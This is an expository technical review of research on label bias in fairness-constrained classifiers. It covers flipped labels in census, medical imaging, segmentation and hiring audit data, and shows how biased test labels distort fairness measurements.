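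Blum and Stangl state the general condition for a population in which the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about each person with the same probability η. Let r be group A's share of the population. When no records are missing, their condition simplifies to

α < (1 − 2η) / (2r(1 − η))

Without a constraint, the same formula with r = 1 gives the limit on the flip rate, so the constraint multiplies that limit by 1/r. When η is one third, the constraint raises the limit from 25% to 50% if A is half the population, and to 100% if A is a quarter or less.

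The proof assumes unlimited data, equal base rates and label flips that are random among the group's positives. Sharma and Deshpande relax one assumption by letting the best classifier's error rate vary from person to person, up to a bound. They also show that the condition is both necessary and sufficient when that rate is the same for everyone.

Equalized odds, the stricter constraint, does not work here because enforcing it exactly on the recorded labels would rule out a perfect classifier. In the example population, 700 people in group A are recorded as unqualified, but 100 of them are really qualified. A classifier that gets everyone right accepts those 100, so its observed false positive rate is 14% in A and zero in B.

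Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample involves missing records. Sharma and Deshpande derive separate conditions for demographic parity, the first of which reduces to the formula above when no records are missing. In the invented groups, demographic parity would lead to the same decisions as equal opportunity.

Another remedy is to give A's recorded positives more weight in training, until they make up the same weighted share of their group as B's positives do. In the example population, each one would count about 1.56 times. The middle row's 90 positive labels then weigh 140, more than its 110 negative labels, and the model accepts these people again. Blum and Stangl prove that this works when flipped labels are the only problem but can fail when records are also missing. The method also assumes that the groups' base rates are equal. If they aren't, the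 weights treat a real difference as a labeling error.

### When a constraint does harm

Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic than Blum and Stangl, concluding that fairness constraints on noisy labels can make a classifier both less accurate and less fair. Blum and Stangl flip labels only in the disadvantaged group, although Wang and colleagues present that earlier result as one about noise that is uniform across groups. The disagreement has more to do with the direction of the label errors. The harmful cases in Wang and colleagues all include unqualified people recorded as qualified, so β is above zero and w is below 1.

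Their first theorem follows from the relation above. Suppose two groups have identical true data and the classifier applies the same rule to both, so they have the same TPR and FPR. The group with correct labels has an observed rate equal to TPR, while the group with some labels flipped in each direction has an observed rate of w × TPR + (1 − w) × FPR. These rates are equal only if TPR equals FPR, so the classifier must accept unqualified people as readily as qualified ones. Requiring the observed rates to be exactly equal therefore makes the classifier useless for both groups.

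One of their worked examples is less extreme. A quarter of one group's labels are wrong, in both directions, and the classifier does not see who belongs to which group. Calculating the results with and without the constraint gives:

| | True positive rate, correctly labelled group | True positive rate, noisy group | Accuracy, correctly labelled group | Accuracy, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
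| No constraint | 100% | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Equal observed true positive rates | 50% | 67% | 50% | 83% |

The constrained classifier harms one group, does not help the other, and leaves a true gap of 17 points between them. It looks perfectly fair on the recorded labels because the rate measured on them is 50% in both groups.

The researchers saw something similar in the Adult census data. They flipped 30% of women's labels in both directions and trained a classifier with and without an equal opportunity constraint. The constraint narrowed the true positive gap from about 5 points to 2. But it also raised the false positive rate from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men, and lowered men's accuracy from 80% to 73%, even though the men's labels were all correct.

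Their larger experiments are weaker evidence about constraints. On five datasets, they compared a constrained model trained on the original labels with one trained on heavily flipped labels (α and β as high as 55%). On Adult, the largest gap in true or false positive rates rose from 0.5% to 8.4%. The comparison doesn't include an unconstrained model, so it can't separate the harm caused by the constraint from the harm caused by the flips.

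Wang and colleagues propose correcting both the training penalty and the constraint with estimates of α and β for each group. When they supplied the true rates, one version cut the gap on Adult to 1.5% and recovered most of the lost accuracy. On the small German loan dataset, the same version widened the gap from 2.7% to 11.8%. Correction also widened the gap when there was little to correct, from 0.5% to more than 3% on Adult with its original labels.

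The derivation also has a flaw. The corrected constraint computes the true rate as (1 − α) × observed TPR + α × observed FPR. For the perfect classifier in the example population, this gives 79% when the correct answer is 100%. The formula would hold if a model's prediction depended on the true label only through the recorded one, but this isn't so when labels are flipped at random. The correction may still help in practice, as several of the experiments suggest, but it does not enforce exactly the constraint it is meant to enforce.

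### Standard fair classifiers under one-sided flips

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, ran the test closest to the favourable theory. They flipped between 0% and 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, and none the other way, then trained about eight fairness methods from standard toolkits. They used the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets, a bank's marketing records and a synthetic set, and left the test labels unaltered.

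Many of the methods became less accurate and less fair as α rose. Reweighing, which resembles the weighting remedy above, stayed stable, as did an adaptive version of it and exponentiated gradient. Grid search was very unstable, even though it comes from the same work as exponentiated gradient. Jackson and colleagues ranked FairEG and FairGS in the same order. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the random mixture used by exponentiated gradient may help.

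The stable exponentiated gradient model had an equalized odds constraint, which in theory rules out the best classifier under these flips. Both can be true because "stable" means only that the error rate and the gap changed little as α rose, and a method can miss the best classifier by a similar margin at every α. The paper proves a guarantee for reweighing, but it covers missing records, not flipped labels.

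Logistic regression with no fairness method was also reasonably stable, and it was often fairer than many of the methods meant to improve on it. When trained on the original labels, it frequently beat fair classifiers trained on biased labels in both accuracy and fairness.

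## Missed diagnoses added to medical image labels

The columns of a table often reveal a person's group, while images vary more in how clearly they do. A neural network can tell a man's chest X-ray from a woman's almost every time, but it does much worse with photographs of the back of the eye. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested whether this difference determines how much missed diagnoses in one group's labels harm a model.

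### How visible the group is

Subgroup separability is their term for how easily a model can predict a patient's group from the image. They measured it by the AUROC of a classifier trained to predict the group, as Ceccon and colleagues did for proxies. They compared eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, using five public datasets split by sex, age, race or skin tone.

In each combination, they randomly picked 25% of the patients with disease in one group, A, and recorded them as healthy. So α is 25% and β is zero in group A, and no labels are flipped in group B. They trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then compared the two sets of networks' accuracy on unaltered test labels. The last column below follows from the group sizes and disease rates they report.

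| Images and group A | Separability | Share of A with disease | Share of all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye (PAPILA), women | 0.64 | 19% | 3.1% |
| Skin (HAM10000), women | 0.72 | 12% | 1.3% |
| Skin (HAM10000), 60 and over | 0.80 | 27% | 1.9% |
| Eye (PAPILA), 60 and over | 0.81 | 30% | 4.5% |
| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k), darker skin | 0.89 | 10% | 0.8% |
| Chest (CheXpert), 60 and over | 0.92 | 94% | 14.3% |
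| Chest (MIMIC), 60 and over | 0.93 | 75% | 12.2% |
| Chest (CheXpert), not white | 0.94 | 91% | 5.0% |
| Chest (MIMIC), not white | 0.95 | 63% | 3.5% |
| Chest (CheXpert), women | 0.98 | 91% | 9.4% |
| Chest (MIMIC), women | 0.99 | 67% | 7.8% |

Where separability was below 0.9, neither group's accuracy fell significantly. Accuracy on the eye photographs rose slightly after the flips, but the rise was not significant and that dataset has only 420 images. Above 0.9, group A's accuracy fell, and it fell further as separability increased. Group B's accuracy did not fall significantly, except for men in the MIMIC data. Jones and colleagues think the networks had learned separate rules for men and women, which left fewer images to learn each rule from.

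The researchers then trained another 165 networks across a range of flip rates, with five settings for each combination and three runs per setting. The datasets ranked in mostly the same order by damage at every rate. As α rose, group A's accuracy fell faster in the datasets with high separability.

### Why a model that cannot see the group does better

Let q be the probability, judging from the image alone, that a patient belongs to group A. Suppose the groups differ only in their flips. A patient with a true chance p of disease then has this chance of a positive label in the dataset:

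q(1 − α)p + (1 − q)p = (1 − αq)p

A model that learns this observed chance and predicts disease when it is above 0.5 will predict disease only if p exceeds 0.5 / (1 − αq). If the image reveals the group, q is 1 for A's patients and their threshold is 0.5 / (1 − α), the same as in the census data. If the image reveals nothing about the group, q is A's share of all patients, and every patient has the same threshold, which is lower than 0.5 / (1 − α).

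In the example population, A is a fifth of the people and α is 25%. A model that can detect the group finds only 56% of A's true positives, as before, because people whose true chance is 0.6 fall below A's bar. A model that cannot detect it has a bar of 0.526 for both groups, so those people pass and the rate stays at 86%. If the features partly reveal the group, a person at 0.6 fails only when their features make it more than two-thirds likely that they belong to A. Jones and colleagues give the same explanation, that performance on the affected group recovers because the model applies to it what it learned from the correctly labelled majority.

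Sharing helps only if correct labels dominate. If A made up four-fifths of the population, the blind model's bar would be 0.625 for everyone. It would reject the people at 0.6 in both groups, so the equal opportunity gap would be zero. Jones and colleagues warn that fairness metrics may miss label bias for this reason when separability is low. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that separability also determines whether biased outlines of structures in images cause a gap between groups or a general loss.

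Another of their tests supports this account. They froze the trained disease networks and retrained only the last layer to predict the group. Networks trained on flipped labels had encoded more information about the group when the images contained more of it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two, so the flips seem to have caused the networks to encode information about the group.

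### Other differences between the datasets

The 0.9 threshold is less reliable than it looks because it also separates the chest X-ray datasets from all the others. Most patients in the chest datasets have a disease label, so changing a quarter of group A's positive labels to negative altered between 3.5% and 14% of all labels in those datasets, compared with at most 4.5% in the eye and skin datasets.

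Accuracy can also hide missed diagnoses when disease is rare, as it hid the errors in the unemployment data. On Fitzpatrick17k, the 8-point drop in true positive rate that Ceccon and colleagues found at α = 20% would lower accuracy among patients with darker skin by at most 0.8 points, which a comparison of ten runs with ten others could easily fail to detect. AUROC can hide missed diagnoses too. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) flipped up to 75% of women's pneumonia labels without significantly changing women's AUROC, although the model missed a significantly larger share of their pneumonia cases. "No significant damage" below 0.9 therefore means no detectable loss of accuracy, and the model may still have missed more diagnoses.

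### The same mammograms, divided in different ways

A cleaner test of separability would keep the images and the task fixed and change only how the images are grouped. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* comes close. Its networks classified 192,090 mammograms by whether the breast tissue was dense. The images were grouped by scanner maker, with 89% from Hologic, 8% from GE and 3% from Fujifilm, and a classifier could identify the maker perfectly. For comparison, the researchers divided the images at random into three equal groups, which no classifier could tell apart.

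Radiologists assign one of four density grades, two of which count as dense. The researchers changed labels only in the lower of these two, where a real mistake is most plausible. For one group at a time, they relabeled 30% of the patients with that grade as non-dense. Most dense images have the lower grade, so α is 27% or 28% for every group.

They set the networks' decision cutoff so that 10% of the validation images labelled non-dense would score above it, once with correct validation labels and once with labels that had the same bias as the training data. The table shows the true positive rate for the corrupted group, measured on correct test labels. The second column is calculated from the image counts.

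| Corrupted group | Dense images among those labelled non-dense | No flips | Flips, cutoff from correct labels | Flips, cutoff from biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 0.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 2.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| A random third | 8% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Hologic | 19% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

When the cutoff was set using correct labels, the random third lost less than one point. GE lost 13 points and Fujifilm 17, although far fewer images in those groups had flipped labels. This is better evidence for the role of separability than the comparison across eleven combinations, because the images and the task are the same in every row.

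Hologic's images were just as easy to identify, yet they lost less than two points because there are more of them. All the makers share one cutoff, and Hologic's images largely determine where it falls. When flips lower the scores of Hologic's dense images, a cutoff chosen on correct labels moves down too. It barely moves when flips lower the scores of Fujifilm's images, so many of those images end up below it.

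Fujifilm's false positive rate also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, so the scores for both its dense and non-dense images had dropped. A lower cutoff for Fujifilm alone would probably recover much of the loss, but the researchers did not try one.

The researchers also examined the networks' features in the layer before the output. Flipping labels made the features of dense images more like those of non-dense images. When the flipped labels were on GE or Fujifilm images, this change was mostly confined to that maker's images. When they were on Hologic images, it affected every maker's images, and when they were in one of three random groups, it affected all three. For groups identifiable from the images, the effect therefore stayed mostly within the group only if the group was small.

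The groups in this study are machines, so the results may not hold for demographic groups, which are often only partly visible. The researchers also tested only one flip rate, in one direction.

### Cutoffs chosen on biased validation labels

The worst result in the table, Hologic's 0.518, comes from the same training labels as the 0.898 beside it. Only the cutoff differs. Let v be the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive. The false positive rate that an analyst measures on the recorded labels is then

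observed FPR = (1 − v) × FPR + v × TPR

Across the whole dataset, corrupting the Hologic labels adds about 23,000 dense images to the 96,000 truly non-dense ones, which makes v about 19.3%. A good model gives those 23,000 images high scores, and each one above the cutoff is counted as a false positive under the recorded labels. To bring the observed false positive rate down to 10%, the cutoff has to rise until most of them fall below it. Even if no truly non-dense image scored above the cutoff, at most 10/19.3, or about 52%, of the mislabelled images could.

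The measured rate of 51.8% matches this limit more closely than it should, since the rate also covers the densest images and some non-dense images passed. The formula still accounts for the size of the collapse, and it explains why the gap between the table's last two columns widens from row to row as v rises.

The higher cutoff applied to images from every maker, so corrupting Hologic's labels lowered GE's true positive rate to 0.828 and Fujifilm's to 0.844, although all their labels were correct. Hologic's false positive rate, measured against the correct labels, was 1.2%. A hospital that checked only the recorded labels would have seen a false positive rate near the 10% it had asked for, and would have had no reason to suspect that the model was missing nearly half of the dense images.

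This failure depends on how a hospital chooses the cutoff. The hospital could instead choose the cutoff that finds, say, 90% of recorded positives. If the only errors are random missed diagnoses, they would not distort that target, for the same reason they do not distort an equal opportunity constraint.

### Removing group information

Hiding group membership from a model looks like an obvious remedy if the model does less harm without that information, and it works in the example population.

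Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, tested removing group information on the same eleven combinations, with half of group A's positive labels flipped to negative. They used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the group from the first network's internal features, and the training penalises the first network whenever the prediction succeeds. On unaltered test labels, this brought little benefit over ordinary training, and where separability was low, it made the models much less accurate for both groups. A second removal method showed the same trends.

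Removal did help group A in one experiment, but only at high separability. In that experiment, the researchers blurred some of A's diseased images instead of flipping labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports a gain for the disadvantaged group at high separability without limiting the claim to blurred images. Its figures pool blurred images, missing patients and flipped labels, so they are not evidence that removal helps with label bias.

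Removing information about the group works better in the example population than in real images, because the example assumes that a model can lose that information and keep everything else. In a real image, the same features may show both the group and the disease. The 2025 paper suggests that this overlap is greater where the group is hard to see, which would explain why removal did the most harm there.

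Hiding the group from the model also spreads the harm from wrong labels across both groups, as removing proxies does with tabular data. In CheXpert, patients aged 60 and over account for about 63% of the positive labels. Changing half of these to negative removes 31% of all positives. A model that could not see age would then predict disease only when the true chance was above about 0.73, even for younger patients, whose labels are correct. The segmentation study likewise found that suppressing group features did no better than ordinary training and could lower performance for the better-off group.

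The 2025 paper proves that removal cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. Removal is effective only if ordinary training would have used the group. Given enough data, ordinary training uses the group only if the group helps to predict the recorded labels. If the test labels have the same bias, the group helps to predict them too, and a model without it scores worse. A developer who tests on a random portion of a biased dataset could therefore reject a model that was better for patients.

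### Labels that were noisy to begin with

All these experiments treat the original labels as correct, which is doubtful for chest X-rays. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, point out that software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. CheXpert's "no finding" label had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) of only 0.76 when checked against radiologists' own annotations. Every significant loss that Jones and colleagues found in 2023 was in chest X-rays, so this doubt applies to their most important results.

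The researchers accept that their datasets may already contain missed diagnoses, but expect these to have less effect than the flips they added. Suppose that 10% of group A's diseased patients already had a negative label. Flipping a quarter of the remaining positives would bring α to 32.5%, and the bar for A would rise from 0.556 to 0.741, instead of from 0.5 to 0.667. The added flips still do harm, but the experiment measures that harm against a baseline that is already biased by an unknown amount.

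Random errors in the test labels would shrink the measured difference in accuracy between two models. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the models' own, the measured difference is the real one multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, a real loss of 5 points would be measured as 4. Random label noise therefore cannot explain the measured losses, because it would make them smaller.

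Bernhardt and colleagues argue that new cutoffs or reweighting can correct for differences in who is in the data and how common disease is, but that the best remedy for systematic missed diagnoses already in the labels, and perhaps the only one, is to label the images again. Without new labels, a model that has learned to miss disease in one group may show no gap between groups on the recorded test labels, and a model that correctly finds those cases may appear unfair.

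## Fairness tests scored against biased labels

Most of the experiments so far altered the training labels and scored the models on unaltered ones. In practice, developers usually split one dataset into training and test sets, so the label errors are in both. The test then measures how well a model agrees with the dataset's labels, and a model can score well while treating one group badly.

### Two models scored on wrong labels

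In the example population, the dataset wrongly records 100 of group A's 400 qualified people as unqualified. Suppose one model makes the right decision about everyone, and another reproduces every recorded label, including the wrong ones.

Those 100 people count as false positives for the perfect model, so it appears to have a false positive rate of 14.3% (100/700) in A and zero in B. The copying model accepts only the 300 people in A who are recorded as qualified. It scores perfectly on every measure that uses the recorded labels, but it misses 25% of A's qualified people and none of B's.

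| | Perfect model, true labels | Perfect model, recorded labels | Copying model, true labels | Copying model, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 0 | −25 points | 0 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 0 | +14.3 points | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in share of accepted people who are qualified | 0 | −25 points | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0 | −10 points | −10 points |

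A developer who chose between the models on accuracy or equalized odds would choose the copying model. Only demographic parity indicates a problem, and that result is convincing only if the developer has reason to think the groups are equally qualified.

A real model can copy errors only if it can predict them. When the flips are random among A's qualified people, the measured equal opportunity gap is still about right, for the reason given earlier, but this is no longer true when the flips follow a feature. Suppose again that all 100 errors affect people from one district, and that a model has learned to reject everyone in A who lives there. Its true positive rate is 65% in A and 86% in B. On the recorded labels, the rate in A is also 86%, because the dataset lists no qualified people from that district for the model to miss. The measured gap is therefore zero, although the true gap is more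 than 21 points.

### Breast scans and the "biased ruler"

Biased test labels can also make a gap look too large. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) called the general problem of scoring against biased labels the "biased ruler" effect. They say the effect was already known for classifiers, but later work on segmentation uses their term. A segmentation model marks every pixel that belongs to an object, such as a tumour, so each label is an outline. The usual score, Dice, is twice the overlap between the predicted and recorded outlines, divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect match scores 1.

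The dataset contains 1,506 breast MRI scans, each with one tumour outline from expert radiologists and another from a segmentation program. A companion audit, *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025), compared the two and found that the program did worse on younger patients, with an average Dice score of 0.81 for those under 40 and 0.86 for those over 55. Age explained only about 1% of the variation in scores between patients, so the bias is weak, though statistically clear.

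Parikh and colleagues trained a model on expert outlines from equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older patients, then scored the same predictions against the expert outlines and the program's outlines. The gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.040 on the expert outlines and 0.056, or 40% larger, on the program's. They tested whether each gap differs from zero but not whether the two gaps differ from each other, so the 40% is a rough figure.

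Training on the program's outlines did real harm. The gap on the expert outlines widened from 0.040 to 0.066.

The gap was still 0.040 when experts outlined the tumours in both the training and the test data. The researchers attribute this to tumours in younger women being harder to outline. The expert labels may also have some age bias, since dense breast tissue obscures tumour edges for radiologists too.

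### A gap that shrinks as the labels get worse

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tracks both the measured and the true gap as label bias increases. One experiment used CelebA, a set of 30,000 photographs of faces with outlines. The researchers shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women and left the men's unchanged. The table gives the gap between men and women in IoU, the overlap between two outlines as a percentage of the total area they cover.

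| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap on the recorded outlines | Gap on the original outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |
| 100% | 2.6 points | 21.0 points |

Someone who saw only the recorded outlines would conclude that the model was becoming fairer. At 50%, the women's test outlines are a random mixture of original and shrunken ones. No model can match both kinds, so any model scores low on women. At 100%, the model behaves like the copying model from the example population. It has learned to draw small outlines for women, and it scores well because the test outlines are small too.

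In the paper's own figures, shrinking the outlines makes the measured gap twice the true one at 50%, although the paper states that it makes the gap too small. The measured gap becomes too small somewhere between 50% and 75%.

In the same data, as with the perfect model, biased labels made a fairer model look less fair. The researchers built a correction that learns how each group's outlines are drawn and then draws everyone's in the men's style. With half the women's outlines shrunk, the correction cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. But the measured gap rose from 11.5 points to 12.0, because correct outlines for women disagree with the shrunken ones. A team without the original outlines would have seen only the measured gap and probably rejected the correction.

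### Auditing the outlines directly

The same paper proposes a way to look for label bias without clean labels. It adapts confident learning, a general method that looks for labels with which a model confidently disagrees:

1. Divide the images into five parts and predict the outlines in each part with a model trained on the other four. No model then judges labels that it was trained on.
2. Set a threshold for each class (object and background). The threshold is the average probability that the models give the class among pixels recorded as belonging to it.
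3. Flag a pixel if the model puts it in the other class with a probability above that class's threshold.

Each group's estimated error rate is its number of flagged pixels divided by the area inside the recorded outlines, the predicted outlines or both. Dividing one group's rate by the other's shows which group has the higher rate of suspected errors. A separate measure indicates the direction of these errors. It is the number of flagged pixels recorded as object minus the number recorded as background, divided by the same area. A negative value suggests that the recorded outlines are too small.

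On CelebA, the estimated error rate for men stayed near 3%. For women, it rose from 3.1% with no corruption to 9.3% when a quarter of their outlines were shrunk and 15.0% when half were. The direction with half shrunk was −6.1%, which correctly indicates that the outlines were too small.

The audit became less able to detect the bias when the researchers shrank all the women's outlines. The ratio between the groups fell and the direction moved back to −2.9%, because the models had learned the shrunken outlines and their predictions differed little from them. When the researchers compared the predictions with the original outlines instead, the error rate was 18.4% for women and 2.2% for men. Relabelling a sample of images could therefore reveal the bias in the case where the audit is least able to detect it.

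Subtle bias is also hard to detect. On microscope images of cells, the ratio between the groups barely changed as the researchers added more biased outlines, which were about 4% too large. In a set of skin lesion photographs, the estimated error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers had changed anything. Worse labelling or images that are harder to outline could explain that difference, and the audit cannot separate the two.

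### Machine labels that resemble the model

Test labels can change the conclusion of a fairness test even when they make the gap between groups smaller. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) studied a dataset of 1,255 neck MRI exams. Experts had outlined the vertebrae and discs in about 40% of the exams, and a program trained on those outlines had labelled the rest.

The researchers trained a model on both kinds of label and took its predictions for 76 exams that experts had outlined. They needed machine outlines of the same exams for comparison, so they trained a second model on expert labels alone, without those 76, and used its output. Then they scored the first model's predictions against each set:

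| | Expert outlines | Machine outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Age gap, in Dice points | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Significant differences by sex, race or age | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |

All 11 significant differences concerned age. The predictions were identical, so the change came entirely from the test labels. Juni and colleagues call this "false confidence", as opposed to the "false magnitude" of the breast study, where the test labels enlarged the gap.

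They attribute it to the fourfold fall in variation within groups, which makes a small difference easier to detect. This cannot fully explain it, because their test for age uses only the ranking of patients' scores, which does not change when all the scores move closer together. Scoring against the machine outlines must also have separated the age groups more cleanly in the ranking. One likely reason is that expert outlines vary from case to case for reasons unrelated to age, and much of that variation disappears when one model is scored against another trained on many of the same labels, because the two tend to make the same errors.

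The 11 results are not independent, since they come from the same exams and closely related scores. The zero does not prove that the model is fair, because with 76 exams, only about 20 of them from Black patients, the tests could miss a real difference. Juni and colleagues recommend reporting the size of a gap as well as its significance, and stating whether people or machines produced the test labels.

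### Fictitious job applicants

Hiring labels are harder to check than tumour outlines, which radiologists can redraw, because no expert can say for certain which rejected applicants deserved an interview. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *The Illusion of Fairness* by using data from an audit study, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ systematically only in the trait under study. For an audit study of age discrimination published in 2019, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities.

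Employers called back 19% of the young applicants, aged 29 to 31, and 14% of the older ones, who were about 50 or 65. The résumés were comparable by design, so the two rates should have been about equal without discrimination. The difference measures the label bias in the group as a whole, but it doesn't identify which individual decisions discrimination changed.

To choose which labels to change, the researchers estimate an individual treatment effect. This is the amount by which being young raises the chance of a callback for someone with a given résumé x:

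τ(x) = P(callback | x, young) − P(callback | x, older)

No employer sees the same applicant at both ages. The researchers therefore train a random forest on the applications and use it to predict each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once with the actual age group and once with the other. The difference between the two predictions is the estimate of τ.

The repair then changes labels in pairs, removing a callback from a young applicant and giving one to an older applicant, until the two groups have equal callback rates. Based on the published counts, this would take about 408 pairs, or 2% of all labels. If the repaired labels were true, α would be about 10% for older applicants and β just under 4% for young ones.

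The published procedure seems to contain a mistake. The text describes changing the labels that discrimination most likely influenced. Among young applicants with callbacks, the procedure chooses those with the largest τ, which makes sense because their youth helped them most. But among older applicants without callbacks, it chooses those with the smallest τ, who by the paper's definition are the people whose age hurt them least. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but if the experiments used the same rule, half of the changed labels were poorly chosen.

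### A model that only looked fair

Sariola and colleagues used the repaired labels to check a common fairness remedy, which randomly deletes older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. Each model selected the 16% of applicants with its highest scores for callbacks. The table gives the false positive rate of random forests for young applicants minus the rate for older ones. A positive number means the model favours the young.

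| Training data | Recorded test labels | Repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.038 | not reported |
| Older applicants deleted to equalise callback rates | −0.031 | 0.042 |
| Repaired labels | not reported | 0.017 |

The remedy seems to have overcorrected slightly in favour of older applicants when the model is scored on the recorded labels, but the same model favours young applicants when scored on the repaired labels. The disparity on the repaired labels was even larger for a neural network, at 0.095.

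The arithmetic is the same as for the perfect model. When a model accepts an older applicant whom employers wrongly rejected, the decision counts as a false positive under the recorded labels, which inflates the older group's false positive rate. When it accepts a young applicant who got a callback only because of age, the decision counts as correct. Both errors make a model that favours the young look fairer. After the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data, the two readings for the random forest moved further apart, to −0.038 and 0.133.

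Training on repaired labels reduced the disparity from 0.042 to 0.017, the 60% reduction the paper reports, and lowered AUROC by about one point. None of the random forests predicted callbacks well, with an AUROC of about 0.58 even on unchanged data.

The 60% figure probably overstates the benefit. The same procedure repaired the better model's training labels and the test labels used to evaluate it, which gives that model an advantage over one trained on recorded labels. The paper also doesn't compare this repair with changing the same number of labels at random, so it is unclear how much the treatment effect estimates contributed.

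### What the repair assumes

The most important assumption is that the groups would have equal callback rates without discrimination. The design of an audit study makes this reasonable. In an ordinary applicant pool, however, one group may be better qualified, and the repair would then erase a real difference.

One of the paper's own experiments has this problem. Speaking Spanish made callbacks more likely, and the researchers resampled the data so that 90% of young applicants and 10% of older ones spoke it. For a neural network trained with equalised callback rates, the disparity was −0.11 on the recorded labels and 0.27 on the repaired ones. The 0.27 is doubtful because, if Spanish is a legitimate qualification, the young applicants in this sample were better qualified and equal callback rates were no longer the right target.

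The researchers also chose to change labels in pairs. Requiring equal callback rates doesn't determine how high those rates should be, so they could instead have added about 1,190 callbacks for older applicants and removed none. That would treat discrimination purely as unfair rejection of older people, and it would give different false positive rates.

The method also assumes that the random forest accurately estimates the effect of age for each résumé, which is a strong assumption given how poorly the model predicts callbacks. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no record of the applicants' true quality, and that the repair could introduce new biases depending on which labels it changes. They tested the method on one dataset, which covers one kind of discrimination.

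### Inferring the true labels

Most datasets do not come from an audit study. Anchlia and Choi, in *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, treat the true label as a hidden variable and use a statistical model to estimate its probability from a person's features, group and recorded label. An auditor can then count people in fractions. Someone with a 70% chance of being qualified counts as 0.7 of a qualified person and 0.3 of an unqualified one. For each group, the estimated true positive rate is

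sum of P(y = 1 | x, g, ỹ) over accepted people / sum of P(y = 1 | x, g, ỹ) over everyone

They tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true labels. A model trained on the true labels was right 72% of the time but scored only 61% on the recorded labels. A model trained on the biased labels was right 61% of the time but scored 64% on the recorded labels. The worse model therefore scored higher, just as the copying model outscores the perfect one in the example population. The better model's equal opportunity gap was 0.20 on the true labels but only 0.04 on the recorded ones. The fractional count estimated this gap at 0.17.

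This success depends on the assumption that the true label is independent of the group, so that both groups have the same base rate. The synthetic data, which come from the earlier work that introduced the statistical model, probably satisfy this assumption, but real data may not. In COMPAS, the method would treat the whole difference in recorded reoffending between Black and white defendants as label bias, even if some of it were real. Anchlia and Choi report that their inferred labels matched 98% of the recorded ones in COMPAS and 97% in Adult. The method therefore changed few labels, but these figures don't show whether it changed the right ones.

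### When random noise leaves a fairness score unchanged

Errors in test labels can mislead a fairness audit even when they are unrelated to group membership. Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, randomly flipped up to 40% of all labels in four datasets before splitting each into training and test sets. They measured fairness by the average absolute odds difference, which is the average of the absolute gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. A lower value looks fairer. Accuracy fell clearly on every dataset except COMPAS, while the average absolute odds difference tended to stay flat or fall.

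Vargas and Delgadillo offer two explanations. The measure may be insensitive to noise, or the noise may blur the differences between groups until models really do treat them more alike. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because they added noise to the training and test labels at the same time.

A calculation shows that noisy test labels are enough to keep the measure flat. Take the model from the census section that finds 56% of qualified people in A and 86% in B, and wrongly accepts 4% of unqualified people in A and 17.5% in B. Now leave the model alone and flip 40% of the test labels at random:

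| | True test labels | 40% of test labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rate | 30.0 points | 21.7 points |
| Gap in false positive rate | 13.3 points | 18.5 points |
| Average absolute odds difference | 21.7 points | 20.1 points |

Half of the people now labeled positive are unqualified, and 31% of those labeled negative are qualified. Each measured rate therefore mixes the two true rates, which narrows the larger gap and widens the smaller one. The average of the two gaps hardly changes, even though the labels are now too unreliable to measure how many qualified people the model rejects in either group.

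## Finding biased hate speech labels with a separate model for each group

Rechecking every label in a large dataset is expensive, so several methods use a model's predictions to choose which labels to recheck. One of the best known is confident learning, introduced by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang in 2021. The audit of image outlines in the previous section adapts this method. Confident learning assumes that errors depend only on the true label, but label bias violates this assumption. A later version runs confident learning separately for each group, and its developers tested it on hate speech labels with real errors.

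### Confident learning

As in the audit of outlines, each prediction comes from a model trained on other records, because a flexible model could memorise a wrong label and reproduce it. For a yes-or-no label, p̂ is the predicted probability that the label is positive. The positive threshold is the average p̂ among records labelled positive, and the negative threshold is the average among records labelled negative. The method flags a negative label if p̂ is at or above the positive threshold, and a positive label if p̂ is at or below the negative threshold. A record with p̂ between the two thresholds keeps its label.

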